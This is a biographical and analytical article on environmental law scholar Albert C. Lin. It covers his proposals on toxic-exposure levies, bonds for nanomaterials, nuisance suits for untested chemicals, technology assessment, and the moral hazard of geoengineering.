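# Albert C. Lin: environmental lawyer and scholar of emerging technology

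## Education, government practice and career at UC Davis

Albert C. Lin is a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Davis. He has written about pollution, public lands and climate policy since the early 2000s, and much of that work is about how law should treat technologies whose harms nobody has yet measured. Readers interested in AI regulation usually come across him through *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article he wrote with Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson. He came to AI regulation from work on toxic chemicals, where injuries often appear decades later and victims can rarely prove who caused them. Author indexes sometimes confuse him with other people named Albert Lin, so it helps to include the middle initial in a search.

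### Training and posts

Lin earned a degree in biology from Emory University in 1992, a master's in public policy from Harvard in 1995 and a law degree from Berkeley in 1996. He then spent two years as a law clerk, a junior lawyer who researches cases and helps a judge draft opinions. He spent the first year with James Browning of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, and the second with Merrick Garland of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal regulations. When President Obama nominated Garland to the Supreme Court in 2016, Lin published an opinion piece arguing for his confirmation.

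From 1998 to 2003, Lin was a trial attorney in the Environment and Natural Resources Division of the US Department of Justice, which handles the federal government's litigation over pollution, wildlife and public land. Its trial attorneys sue companies that break environmental statutes and defend federal agencies when companies, states or campaign groups challenge a rule or permit. Lin's curriculum vitae, UC Davis School of Law's *Albert C. Lin*, lists a Special Achievement Award in 2000 but none of his cases. His first two articles after law school date from the end of this period. One, subtitled "A Democrat's Undemocratic Acts?", criticised President Clinton's creation of national monuments. The other, on fair notice, dealt with how clearly an agency must announce what a regulation requires before it can penalise someone for breaking it, a question that government enforcement lawyers meet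 in practice.

He joined UC Davis in 2003. His CV lists "2003–present" beside his named chair, the Martin Luther King Jr. professorship, but 2003 is the year he arrived, and his articles from 2005 and 2006 describe him as an acting professor. He teaches environmental law, international environmental law, public land law, evidence, and a course called Emerging Technologies and the Environment. The evidence course relates to his early writing, much of which is about injured people who lose in court because they cannot prove their case. He has coordinated the school's environmental law certificate programme since 2005, and his faculty profile, UC Davis School of Law's *Albert C. Lin*, also lists him as co-director of the California Environmental Law and Policy Center.

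Lin co-wrote the casebook *Environmental Policy Law* with Holly Doremus and Ronald Rosenberg. He joined for the fifth edition in 2008, when Thomas Schoenbaum was also an author, and stayed for the sixth in 2012. He published his own book on technology and environmental law, *Prometheus Reimagined*, in 2013. He also advised the Government Accountability Office on a 2010 report about geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and served on a National Academies committee on the subject from 2018 to 2021.

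In an early profile by a student group, Environmental Law Society's *Albert Lin*, Lin said that law can be a tool for solving problems and also "a battleground between different interests seeking to advance their views of the good". His first two substantial articles at Davis roughly reflect these two views, as he designed a legal tool in the 2005 article and wrote about conflict between interests in the 2006 one.

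### Rules before harm and liability after it

If a factory releases a solvent that may cause lung cancer, and any cancer would appear twenty-five years after a neighbour inhaled it, the law can respond in several ways.

Ex ante regulation means rules that apply before harm occurs. For example, an agency can require a factory to test a solvent, cap its releases through a licence, or tax each tonne released. Ex post liability is legal responsibility that a court imposes after harm has occurred. A neighbour who falls ill can sue the factory and collect damages if she can show that the solvent made her ill.

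A public nuisance claim challenges an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, in this case the right to air that does not endanger health. States and cities often bring these claims, and they can ask the court to make the factory stop, with or without also seeking money. While writing in 2005, Lin was following one such case, in which eight states and New York City had sued five power companies to force cuts in their carbon dioxide emissions, without seeking damages. The trial court dismissed the suit that September because it raised a political question that judges should not decide.

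In *Beyond Tort* (2005), Lin follows the legal economist Steven Shavell on when regulating in advance works better than suing after harm occurs. Lawsuits cost less to run because nobody spends anything until there is harm, and they suit cases where the company knows its risks better than the government does. Regulation works better when an injury is hard to trace to its source, or when the company may be bankrupt by the time anyone sues. The solvent presents both problems. The company's supposed advantage in knowledge also matters little here, because a company that would have to pay for any harm it discovered has little reason to look for it.

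### *Beyond Tort* and the problem of proof

Injured people sue for damages under tort law. Lin opens with a 2004 estimate that fine particles from American power plants cause nearly 24,000 deaths and 38,200 non-fatal heart attacks a year. He expects the companies to compensate few of the victims, if any, because a plaintiff has to prove both that the substance can cause her disease (general causation) and that it caused her own case (specific causation).

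Epidemiology, which compares rates of disease between groups of people, can answer the first question but was not designed to answer the second. Many courts bridge the gap by requiring the rate among exposed people to be at least twice the rate among the unexposed. If the solvent raises the rate of lung cancer by 40 per cent, a town that would have had 100 cases has 140. The factory caused 40 of them, but nobody can tell which. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is 40 in 140, or about 29 per cent, and a civil court requires more than 50 per cent. All 140 patients therefore lose, and the factory pays nothing for the 40 cancers it caused. They would still lose if researchers were 99 per cent sure of the 40 per cent figure.

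After twenty-five years, the neighbour may be unable to show when or how much she was exposed, the time limit for suing may have passed, and the company may no longer exist. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges also screen scientific testimony for reliability before a jury hears it, and much of the evidence in toxic injury cases fails that test. For most substances, little evidence exists. Lin cites a 1990 report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) which found that only a tenth of 200 known air pollutants had been tested to see whether they cause cancer or mutations. A few "signature" diseases, such as asbestosis, are easier to link to their cause because they are very rare without exposure to one particular substance.

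His remedy is to stop asking who made whom ill. The federal government would charge each large polluter a levy at the time of release. The size of the levy would depend on four things:

- how much the polluter releases
- how many people it is likely to reach, and at what dose
- the risk of illness at that dose
- what the illness would cost the victims

Lin gives the example of an oil refinery whose sulphur dioxide is expected to cause fifty extra cases of lung disease and ten extra deaths a year. The refinery pays the expected cost of those injuries every year. In return, nobody can sue it for them, but people can still sue over its other pollutants or unexpected effects of the sulphur dioxide.

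The money goes into personal accounts for the people exposed, whether or not they fall ill. An agency would estimate each person's exposure from information as crude as home and work addresses, and the holder could spend the balance only on insurance, medical care or prevention. The scheme is workable because it pays for risk. If it paid only the sick, the levies would cover the extra sixty victims but not the many others who would have had lung disease anyway. Officials would then have to tell the two groups apart, which again requires proof of specific causation. Lin finds this flaw in three earlier schemes, proposed by the Environmental Law Institute, Robert Rabin and Clifford Fisher between 1983 and 2001, which would have had officials instead of courts decide what caused each person's illness.

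Japan had already tried a similar system. A 1973 law compensated people with respiratory disease in heavily polluted districts without requiring individual proof, funded mainly by a charge on sulphur oxides. By 1986, more than 100,000 patients in those districts had been certified. But the charge on current emissions was paying for illness caused by past ones, so as emissions fell, the government had to raise the rate per tonne. Industry objected, and in 1988 the government closed the scheme for respiratory disease to new patients. Lin takes this as evidence that such a system can run on rough information. It is at least as good evidence that companies will not keep paying once the charge no longer matches what they emit, which is why he wants levies based on the risk each polluter creates.

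The main objection to the proposal is that levies this precise need a lot of data, and Lin concedes that the information for a full system did not exist in 2005. He hoped that cheap wireless sensors, computer models of how pollution spreads, and toxicogenomics, the study of how poisons affect genes, would help supply it. For risk figures, he cited an EPA database covering more than 500 chemicals. Yet the EPA warns, in a passage he quotes in a footnote, that nobody can validly use those values to predict accurately how many people will fall ill, and the refinery's bill depends on that prediction. Some of the dispersion models he cites matched real measurements only to within a factor of ten.

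He answers that the scheme needs a reasonable basis rather than a precise one, that regulators already set safety limits on rougher assumptions, and that a pilot could begin with a few well-studied pollutants. That seems right for sulphur dioxide. It is a much weaker answer for the thousands of substances that nobody has studied, which the proposal leaves to the tort system, even though that system's failure was the reason for writing the article. Someone who gets cancer will also have been paid only for the risk, and the account would cover only the part of an insurance premium that reflects the added danger, so she would have to pay the rest herself.

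### What counts as harm

*Beyond Tort* proposes paying people who have been put at risk but are not ill, so it assumes that being put at risk is itself a loss. The article calls the opposite view "debatable" but does not argue against it. Lin (2006) defends the assumption in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law*.

Lin starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the state may restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He treats it as a rule about jurisdiction. A finding of harm gives the state power to act, but whether it should act is a separate decision that depends on costs, uncertainty and social priorities. Environmental law relies on the concept of "harm" throughout but rarely defines it.

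Lin adapts his definition of harm from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that harm in criminal law is a setback to someone's interests that is also a wrong. Lin drops the requirement of a wrong. A brickyard that was there before the houses and obeys every regulation does nothing wrong, yet its dust and noise plainly harm the people next door. Lin therefore defines harm as a setback to human interests that the community's norms treat as significant. On this account, no instrument can detect harm, because calling something harmful is a judgement about which interests matter.

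Long before any tumour, a laboratory may find chromosome damage in the blood of the neighbour exposed to the solvent. Courts have split on whether that damage is an injury she can sue over. Lin acknowledges that cancer takes something like four to six mutations in critical genes, that many people with damaged cells never fall ill, and that if any damage counted, an evening in a smoky casino would be an injury. He therefore focuses on the risk that the damage means for her. Unlike a skydiver, who chooses risk and even values it, the neighbour did not choose hers, may not know about it and could avoid it only at great cost. Lin concludes that imposing a significant risk on someone in that position is a harm because it interferes with her autonomy, which the harm principle exists to protect. He does not conclude that she should be able to sue. Government regulation may be the better response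 to small risks spread over many people.

Lin makes a similar argument about fear. In a proposed rule on defective medical gloves, the Food and Drug Administration had put a monetary value on the anxiety that better gloves would spare people. The EPA put no such value on fear, and Lin argues that it therefore undervalued its own rules, as well as research that would reduce the uncertainty people fear.

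Critics argue that if risk and fear are harms, nearly everything anyone does harms somebody, and a principle meant to limit government lets it intervene anywhere. Richard Epstein had complained that a shield of individual liberty had become a sword against it. Lin answers that the concept of harm has grown mostly because people understand longer chains of cause and effect and more of them live closer together. He also relies on the word "significant" to exclude trivial harms. This defends the growth of environmental law better than it defends the harm principle. Lin himself ends by suggesting that the principle's main use today may be to remind people how connected they are, which does little to limit the state. A test based on community norms also gives little help where the community is divided, as he admits it is over protecting endangered species for their own sake.

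Lin leaves open the problem of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The solvent's risk can at least be estimated, but in 2006 there was almost no data for estimating the risks of nanotechnology, and he doubted that the harm principle alone could justify acting on a mere possibility.

### Other environmental writing and public comment

Most of Lin's later work covers more familiar topics in environmental law. He has written about states that sue the federal government over environmental policy (2020), the Trump administration's treatment of regulatory science (2019), and climate targets, the subject of several articles including *Making Net Zero Matter* (2022) and *Fixing Net Zero Leakage* (2023). The UC Davis School of Law list has four other articles from 2024, the year of the AI article. In them, he discusses indoor air, rationing the use of public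 lands, and public insurance as a way to move people out of places threatened by climate change, and defends the two-degree warming target. He also published articles on public nuisance in 2010, 2012, 2018 and 2020.

Reporters have asked him to comment on Garland's nomination, a Supreme Court challenge to the Clean Air Act, opioid lawsuits and chemicals. Several of the chemical stories concern PFAS, a large family of synthetic compounds called "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. In 2019 he wrote an opinion piece on them for the magazine *Undark*, "For Toxic 'Forever' Chemicals, We Need More Than a Temporary Fix". More recently he spoke to *Undark* for a story on drug companies' resistance to state PFAS laws, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Faculty News*. The legal news site Law.com has also quoted him on an EPA proposal to make its chemical risk evaluations less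 stringent, as the school reported in *Professor Lin Quoted in Law.com About EPA Proposal to Weaken Chemical Risk Evaluations*.

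## Legal tools for technologies whose harms are unknown

Lin ended his 2006 article on harm by doubting that the mere possibility of harm could justify regulating nanotechnology. Most American environmental statutes likewise let an agency act only once it has evidence of a risk, but a new product can reach millions of homes before anyone has gathered that evidence. Between 2007 and 2018, Lin wrote a book and a series of articles about what the law could do in the meantime. He proposed a new statute and a new kind of lawsuit, argued for giving the public more say, and looked for ways agencies could act faster.

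### Why existing statutes fit nanomaterials badly

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of 100 nanometres or less; a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Manufacturers want them because they behave differently from the same substances in bulk. *Size Matters* (Lin 2007) argues that this difference is also the reason to worry about them. Smaller particles have more surface for their weight, which makes them more reactive, and some may travel from the airways to the brain. At the time, hundreds of products already contained nanomaterials, including sunscreens, tennis rackets and stain-resistant trousers. The federal government devoted less than 4 per cent of its spending on nanotechnology research to health and environmental effects.

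Lin acknowledges that the evidence of danger was limited. Carbon nanotubes inflamed the lungs of mice more than quartz dust did, but the researchers had put the nanotubes directly into the windpipe, and other studies found less serious effects. In Germany, at least 110 people reported severe breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but regulators' tests later suggested that the spray contained no nanoparticles. Lin expected proper risk assessments to take at least another decade.

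The most likely source of authority over nanomaterials was the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal statute on industrial chemicals. As the Act stood in 2007, a company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical and could go ahead if the agency did not act within ninety days. The company had to submit any safety data it already had but did not have to generate new data, and only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety tests. The EPA could require tests if it first found that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, but this was hard to establish for an untested chemical. It could also require tests for chemicals made in substantial quantities, but few nanomaterials were.

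Restricting a chemical was even harder. The EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk, weigh it against the chemical's benefits and choose the least burdensome measure that would work. In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down most of the agency's asbestos ban under this test, even though the EPA had relied on more than a hundred studies. A ban on a particle based on only a few mouse studies would have failed the same test.

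The Act also left out food, drugs and cosmetics, and an EPA regulation exempted chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less, an exemption that would include most nanomaterials. Some companies did not accept that their materials were new, and factories making carbon nanotubes filed the safety sheets for ordinary graphite. Permits under the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act control what leaves a factory's chimneys and pipes, so they do not cover sunscreen that washes off swimmers.

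Lin argues that under these laws an agency may regulate a substance only if it can prove a risk, and must otherwise treat an untested substance like a safe one. He favors a precautionary approach, acting against a serious possible harm before its probability is known. This is also his answer to the doubt he raised in 2006. He now treats precaution as a modification of Mill's harm principle, limited to harms that are scientifically plausible and either serious or irreversible. He uses it to justify moderate duties but rejects a ban, which he thinks would be politically impossible and would drive research abroad.

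He also thought the industry had reason to want rules, because of what had happened with genetically modified crops. In 1986 the federal government declared, with little public input, that existing statutes were enough to regulate biotechnology. In 2000, a modified corn called StarLink, which regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in food for people. Recalls, lawsuits and rejected exports followed, and opponents of biotechnology cited the case for years.

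### A bond against the worst case

The trigger for Lin's proposed scheme is the decision to make or import a product containing nanomaterials. The company would have to notify the EPA before manufacture, label the product and say how the material differs from its bulk form. If the particles are "free", as in a sunscreen, and not locked into something solid like a racket frame, three more duties apply:

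- The company runs quick laboratory tests for toxicity before sale. It can still sell a material that fails if further research shows that people can use it safely.
- It monitors the product's effects after sale and reports to the EPA, which can order more tests or stop sales.
- It posts a bond, which is money put up in advance to cover damage the product may cause.

The bond is the most original part. An independent scientific board would identify the most damaging plausible scenario, and the EPA would set the bond high enough to pay for that damage. The bond would last fifteen years, or long enough to learn a reasonable amount about long-term effects. If a company posted $20 million and could show at the end that the damage, including future damage, should not exceed $5 million, it would get $15 million back with interest. The rest would go into a trust fund for later victims.

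Lin borrows the idea of a bond from coal mining, where companies already post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land. Liability imposed after harm occurs gives a company an incentive to stay ignorant. A bond reverses that incentive because the company gets its money back by doing research.

The main weakness of the bond is that its amount is hard to set. An engineer can estimate the cost of refilling a mine pit, but Lin says in the same article that risk assessment for nanotechnology is "simply not possible". He suggests that the board look at similar substances whose toxicity is known. But the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had singled out nanotubes for their resemblance to asbestos, and one estimate put the eventual cost of asbestos liability at $200 billion. A bond of even a small fraction of that would keep nanotubes off the market, and a much smaller one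 would cover little of the damage in the worst case.

The refund could also come too early. The cancer in the earlier solvent example took twenty-five years to appear, so a company could collect its refund ten years before the first tumour. And because the bond works alongside the tort system, a plaintiff still has to prove causation, which *Beyond Tort* had shown to be nearly impossible. The bond only guarantees that there will be money to pay her if she wins. Labels would help her show that she was exposed, which is only part of what she has to prove.

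Lin concedes that the bond would slow useful products and favour large companies. He replies that start-ups could stick to research, which needs no bond, and find a larger partner to sell the product, as small drug developers do. He adds that the cost would screen out the less valuable uses first, which could be good if the most profitable uses are also the most useful to society. But the most profitable uses often aren't the most useful. For example, an expensive face cream may well earn more than a cheap water filter.

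He also considers the worry that officials would keep bonds they should return. He proposes putting the forfeited money in a trust fund that the EPA does not control, letting outside scientists decide on refunds, and allowing companies to appeal to a court.

The law blog Technology Law Source (2007) complained that most of what Lin says about the risks and the statutes had already appeared in papers from the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, and that his summaries could have been better balanced. The criticism is fair for the first half of the article but less so for the bond. The Center's proposal, by the former EPA official J. Clarence Davies, would have required each company to submit a plan showing that its product's risks were acceptable. Lin objected that nobody could yet produce the test results such a plan would need. A milder version of the same objection applies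 to his own worst-case analysis.

### Suing a company for failing to test

By 2010, Lin had turned from nanomaterials to chemicals in general and from legislation to the courts. A 1998 EPA study covered the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. It found no public toxicity data for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for 7 per cent. Even less was known about some 80,000 others. A voluntary programme launched that year was supposed to fill the gaps for the high-volume chemicals by 2005, but by 2007 the EPA had final submissions for only about half of those that companies had agreed to cover.

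In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, Lin (2010) attributes this ignorance to rational decisions by companies. Tests are expensive and rarely help to sell a chemical, and companies must report bad results to the EPA, which may lead to regulation or lawsuits. Companies also did not always report what they knew. When the EPA offered in 1996 to reduce penalties for failures to report, they handed over 11,000 studies.

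Lin thought a law requiring comprehensive testing would meet "formidable political resistance", so he proposed a public nuisance claim that would not depend on such a law. If a company sold a solvent across a whole state without ever testing whether it causes cancer, the failure to test would be grounds for a suit, even if nobody was ill. The state's attorney general would normally bring the suit, since a private person can sue only for a "special injury" different in kind from the public's.

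The attorney general has to show that the company substantially and unreasonably interfered with a public right. She argues that selling an untested solvent puts everyone's health at risk, and that without data neither officials nor residents can protect themselves. Courts disagree about whether the company must also be at fault, but Lin points out that manufacturers already have a duty under tort law to test their products, though courts rarely enforce it. Most courts also ask whether the defendant controlled the thing that caused the nuisance, which defeats many claims over products sold long ago. Control should be less of an obstacle here, because the company can still test the solvent even if it no longer controls the drums it sold.

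If the state wins, the court orders the company to carry out the tests. In this respect the claim is more traditional than the nuisance suits over tobacco and handguns, since public authorities historically used nuisance law to change a defendant's conduct and could seldom get damages. The test results could help regulators set limits, and could also help the factory's neighbour, who previously could not show that the solvent causes cancer in anyone.

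The claim avoids the problem of causation, but a judge still has to find a "substantial" interference without evidence that the solvent hurts anybody. Lin says that many untested chemicals will turn out to be harmless. He argues that the ignorance is itself harmful because it prevents those responsible for public health from protecting it. He also offers an alternative theory based on a right to information.

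It is harder to show that such a right exists. Donald Gifford, a legal scholar critical of broad nuisance claims, distinguishes a public right from the public interest. Good medical care is in the public interest, but the common law gives people no right to it, and a court could easily say the same about toxicity data. Lin's claim would require judges to recognise a new right at a time when critics were already complaining that the doctrine had no boundaries.

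Another objection is that judges, who are not toxicologists, would have to decide which tests the company must run and when it has done enough. Lin addresses this in the last part of the article, where he describes tests on cells and live animals and suggests guidelines for courts. Even with good guidelines, a court would be deciding for one company and one chemical what an agency could decide for a whole industry. *The Knowledge Remedy*, a law review article on what judges can do when a case depends on safety studies that do not exist, also points out that defendants who run their own tests have an interest in limiting or manipulating the research. A useful order would therefore have to specify the methods in advance and let outsiders check the results.

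Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, so much of Lin's criticism describes the old law. The EPA must now examine chemicals already on the market as well as new ones, according to the legal news service Law360. The agency can also order a company to run tests without first writing a regulation. These changes make the nuisance claim less necessary, at least while the EPA is willing to use its powers.

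### Technology assessment and the public's role

The bond and the nuisance suit both address whether a substance is toxic, but not whether people want a technology at all or how else it might affect them. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, carried out while its development can still be changed.

The US Congress provided the model in 1972 when it created the Office of Technology Assessment. The office's staff studied technical subjects for congressional committees and set out the policy options, but left the choice to the politicians. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, which gave it some protection against partisan control. But a new Republican majority, looking for spending to cut, closed it in 1995. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere.

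Lin (2011), in *Technology Assessment 2.0*, argues for reworking technology assessment for emerging technologies. He believes rapid technological change will be critical to solving many of society's problems, so he does not seek to stop it. By 2011, Europe had eighteen technology assessment agencies, and some had gone beyond expert reports. In participatory technology assessment, organisers bring laypeople together, teach them about a technology and report their informed views to decision-makers.

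*Size Matters* already gives Lin's reasons for wanting the public involved. Early federal oversight of genetic engineering relied on a committee of mostly scientists, and Lin cites Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, who argued that biotechnology had become a matter for officials and technical experts instead of democratic politics. An assessment by experts alone can therefore be captured even without bribery, because the experts share the field's assumptions. Including laypeople helps, although whoever selects and briefs them still has a lot of influence.

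It is less clear that deliberation changes decisions. Lin describes a study in which groups of citizens received background information on nanotechnology. Fifty-five per cent wanted government control beyond voluntary standards, while 11 per cent thought voluntary standards were enough. Participants also favoured safety tests before products went on sale. Congress did not turn these clear and fairly sensible views into a nanotechnology safety law. Lin still argues for consulting people, but says it has to happen early. Once people have taken sides on a technology, they tend to read new evidence as support for what they already think, and discussion may get harder even as the facts become clearer.

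Lin developed the theme in his 2013 book *Prometheus Reimagined*. According to UC Davis School of Law's *New Book by Professor Albert Lin* (2013), the book calls for a more democratic approach to regulating technology, with law that treats technology, health and the environment as connected. Lin writes in the book that societies often promote a new technology "without seriously considering its broader consequences", which is especially troubling when the harm may be irreversible.

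The announcement lists artificial intelligence alongside synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering, but only as a technology that might develop faster than the law. Its examples of harm are genetically modified food and climate change. David Winickoff of Berkeley praised the book's historical detail and "some good policy ideas", but he was endorsing it for the launch, so his praise is weak evidence of how scholars received it. Lin used history in a similar way in a 2014 article on energy. According to LPDD, a project on the law of cutting carbon emissions, he studied three existing energy technologies for lessons about assessing newer ones.

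### Acting before a technology is entrenched

Assessment and regulation are both slow. To issue a rule, a federal agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, which can take years. Lin (2016) argues in *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation* that a new technology can become entrenched and difficult to undo in that time, even if it proves harmful.

His remedy uses a power that agencies already have. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, lets an agency skip public notice and comment when it has "good cause". Lin considers this the most promising way for the EPA to respond quickly in urgent cases. The article's title compares such a rule to a preliminary injunction, the order a court uses to keep things as they are until it can hear the full case. Lin studied the EPA's record with the exception and found that it did not support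 the concern that officials would abuse the exception to avoid inconvenient comments.

The courts are a bigger obstacle, because they read the exception narrowly and can strike down a rule if they think the agency had time to ask for comments. It is hard to prove that a possible harm nobody has measured is an emergency. The exception also removes only a procedural step. Under the chemicals law that Lin criticised in 2007, the EPA would still have had to show an unreasonable risk before restricting a nanomaterial. Interim rules therefore work best where a statute already lets the agency act on limited evidence.

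### Innovation by many small actors

These tools are easiest to use against a company that regulators can find and that has something to lose. *Herding Cats* (2018), which UC Davis School of Law lists with the subtitle "Governing Distributed Innovation", deals with technologies that many separate people develop at once. Thousands of people working in garages and small laboratories are harder to regulate than a few large manufacturers, because they may not know that a rule applies to them and agencies may be unaware of their work.

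A footnote in *Size Matters* cites research suggesting that bonds suit industries with relatively few polluters, because somebody has to collect the money, monitor each polluter and pay the refunds. A hobbyist also could not post a bond large enough to cover the worst case. A nuisance suit against one hobbyist would cost the state far more than the test it wanted, and would do nothing about the others.

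Another footnote in the same article suggests a partial solution. Two researchers had proposed bonds for genetically modified crops and recommended that manufacturers post them instead of farmers, because there are fewer manufacturers and they have more money. The same reasoning would support placing duties on companies that supply small inventors, such as those selling made-to-order DNA to amateur biologists, though this would work only while the inventors still need a supplier.

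## Governing geoengineering research and use

Lin has written about geoengineering since *Geoengineering Governance* (2009), and it is the first subject on which he dealt at length with risks to the whole planet. Geoengineering is hard to regulate because one government, or even one very rich person, might be able to alter the climate for everybody, whereas the difficulty with amateur biologists is that there are so many of them.

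There are two main kinds of geoengineering. Removing carbon dioxide from the air acts on the cause of warming, but slowly. One method is to scatter iron on the ocean to feed plankton that absorb carbon, but in one model, fertilising the entire Southern Ocean took up at most 11 per cent of humanity's 2004 emissions. Reflecting sunlight, most likely with tiny particles sprayed into the stratosphere, cools the surface directly without removing carbon dioxide. It could work quickly, but no country could opt out of it. It might also disrupt the Asian and African monsoons, on which billions of people depend for food, and it would do nothing to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. Once begun, it might have to continue for several hundred years, because if it stopped, the suppressed warming would return too fast for people or ecosystems to adapt, a danger known as the termination problem.

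People sometimes compare geoengineering to a thermostat. In *Geoengineering's Thermostat Dilemma*, Lin (2012) thought the comparison too simple but used it to ask who should control the technology, and what say scientists and private groups should have alongside governments.

### The moral hazard argument

In climate policy, "moral hazard" refers to the worry that the prospect of geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Economists use the term for cases such as an insured shopkeeper who may stop locking his door. By 2013 many people had dismissed the worry about geoengineering. A British parliamentary committee had said it was not "evidence-based" and that geoengineering research might just as easily frighten people into cutting emissions faster.

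In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, Lin (2013) argues that it was premature to dismiss the moral hazard concern. He admits that the insurance analogy is imperfect, because the public is partly both the insurer and the insured. He therefore adds risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks, like drivers who speed up once they wear seat belts. Geoengineering is at best a partial and temporary remedy. If voters mistake it for full insurance, they may burn more fuel and stop supporting costly climate policies, and governments may move money away from emission cuts.

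Nobody can test this directly. A researcher would have to know what a country's climate policy would have been without geoengineering, and evidence gathered after deployment would come too late to be much use. Lin therefore relies on indirect evidence, starting with insurance. One study found that traffic deaths rose by 2 per cent for every percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Federal flood insurance appears to have encouraged building on flood plains. But workplace injuries do not necessarily rise when workers' compensation becomes more generous, apparently because employers with bad safety records pay higher premiums.

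Lin also draws on psychology, noting that people tend to underrate the risks of things they think are very beneficial, and that technology offers a feeling of control that negotiations over emissions do not. In a British public consultation, participants described stratospheric particles as "easy to switch off", even though the organisers had told them about the technique's difficulties. People whose cultural values favour hierarchy and individual self-reliance tend to doubt climate change, but studies found them more open to the evidence when researchers presented nuclear power as a solution. Lin expects geoengineering to have a similar appeal.

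Lin's political argument is that a politician who does not want to raise fuel prices can point to a technological fix that may arrive one day, and that industries that would pay for emission cuts have a strong incentive to encourage this. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had financed attacks on climate science while its scholars promoted research into reflecting sunlight.

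Lin also looks at adaptation, measures such as sea walls that help people live with a changed climate. In the 1990s policymakers avoided discussing it because they feared weakening support for emission cuts. They later accepted it, but the prospect of flooded coasts did not prompt a rush to cut emissions. Lin takes this as a reason to doubt that talk of geoengineering would shock people into action. But he concedes that nobody can tell whether adaptation weakened efforts to cut emissions, which were already faltering.

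The political argument is the most convincing of these. Moral hazard, as Lin explains, requires people to have some control over the risk, as drivers do when they choose their speed. One voter has almost no effect on the world's emissions, but a government or an oil company has considerable influence. The point about climate sceptics is weaker than he suggests, since people who already oppose emission cuts have little support to withdraw. If geoengineering makes some of them accept that warming is real, support for cuts could even increase.

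The climate scientist Mike MacCracken (2012) objected that the article's abstract called geoengineering risky without comparing it with the alternatives. He wrote that the relevant question is relative risk, because every available choice would probably have bad consequences. His complaint about the abstract is fair, but the moral hazard argument requires only that geoengineering be worse than cutting emissions and make those cuts less likely, not that it be worse than unchecked warming.

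### Borrowing the insurers' remedies

Insurers have ways of discouraging carelessness, and Lin adapts four of them:

- Countries would agree in advance on whether, and under what narrow conditions, anyone may use geoengineering.
- Part of any research budget would pay for telling the public about its limits, including vivid accounts of the worst cases.
- Support for geoengineering would depend on other climate action. For example, a group of countries might pledge twenty dollars for adaptation for every dollar spent on geoengineering research.
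- Bodies with no stake in the technology would oversee it, and an official "mitigation advocate" would keep making the case for emission cuts.

Lin thinks it would be undemocratic for governments to keep geoengineering research quiet. His own evidence suggests that doing so could reduce the moral hazard, since people compensate only for safety measures they notice. He also rejects using the bond he proposed for nanomaterials in 2007 to govern geoengineering, because the possible damage is too large, money could not make up for much of it, and victims would struggle to prove what caused it. Instead, he would give the countries most at risk, such as those that depend on the monsoon, a significant and perhaps decisive say.

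The difficulty with the third remedy is that governments would have to promise more emissions cuts, when they would be considering geoengineering largely because they had failed to cut emissions. Lin responds that countries wary of geoengineering could make their consent conditional on those cuts, and should insist on seeing them first. This would give them little leverage over a country willing to go ahead alone.

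### Later evidence on moral hazard

Christine Merk and colleagues tested the claim on individuals in a 2016 experiment in Germany with more than 650 participants. People who learned about stratospheric particles spent more to offset emissions than those who did not, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat. This reaction, which the British committee had thought plausible, counts against the simplest version of Lin's claim. Lockley and Coffman (2016), in *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering*, suggest that researchers had generally misapplied the term, which may explain why experiments had trouble finding the expected effect.

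The result is much weaker evidence about politicians and companies. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* also treats "moral hazard" as a misnomer, but it describes the crowding out of emission cuts as "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will exploit it. Lin became more cautious over time. In 2013 he concluded that geoengineering "will likely undermine" emission cuts. In 2016 he called the size of the psychological effect open to debate, and in a 2017 San Francisco Chronicle opinion piece he wrote that reflecting sunlight "could prove to be a dangerous distraction" if it helped weaken other policies. This conditional claim fits the evidence better than his 2013 conclusion.

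Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, argue from American history that dismissing geoengineering because of moral hazard is often unproductive. Lin treats moral hazard as a reason to attach conditions to research rather than to dismiss geoengineering. Most of his later work on the subject is about what those conditions should be.

### Why small experiments caused large disputes

In 2010, Lin was a consultant on a review of federal geoengineering research by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The GAO estimated that year that the government was spending less than $2 million on research directly about geoengineering, and it called for a coordinated federal strategy. Scientists were by then becoming interested in outdoor experiments, two of which ran into trouble.

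A British project called SPICE planned to spray 150 litres of water from a tethered balloon to see how the equipment moved in the wind. The test would have blocked almost no sunlight and had received more review than university research normally gets. The organisers still cancelled it, partly because some of the researchers had applied for a patent and partly because critics saw it as a step towards deployment. In a second case, a Haida village in British Columbia paid the American businessman Russ George to dump more than 100 tons of iron into the Pacific. The villagers hoped for more salmon, while George also wanted to test whether the ocean would store carbon. Lin responded in 2012 with an opinion piece calling for oversight that was "comprehensive, global and backed by sanctions", according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Lin Publishes Op-ed on Geoengineering*.

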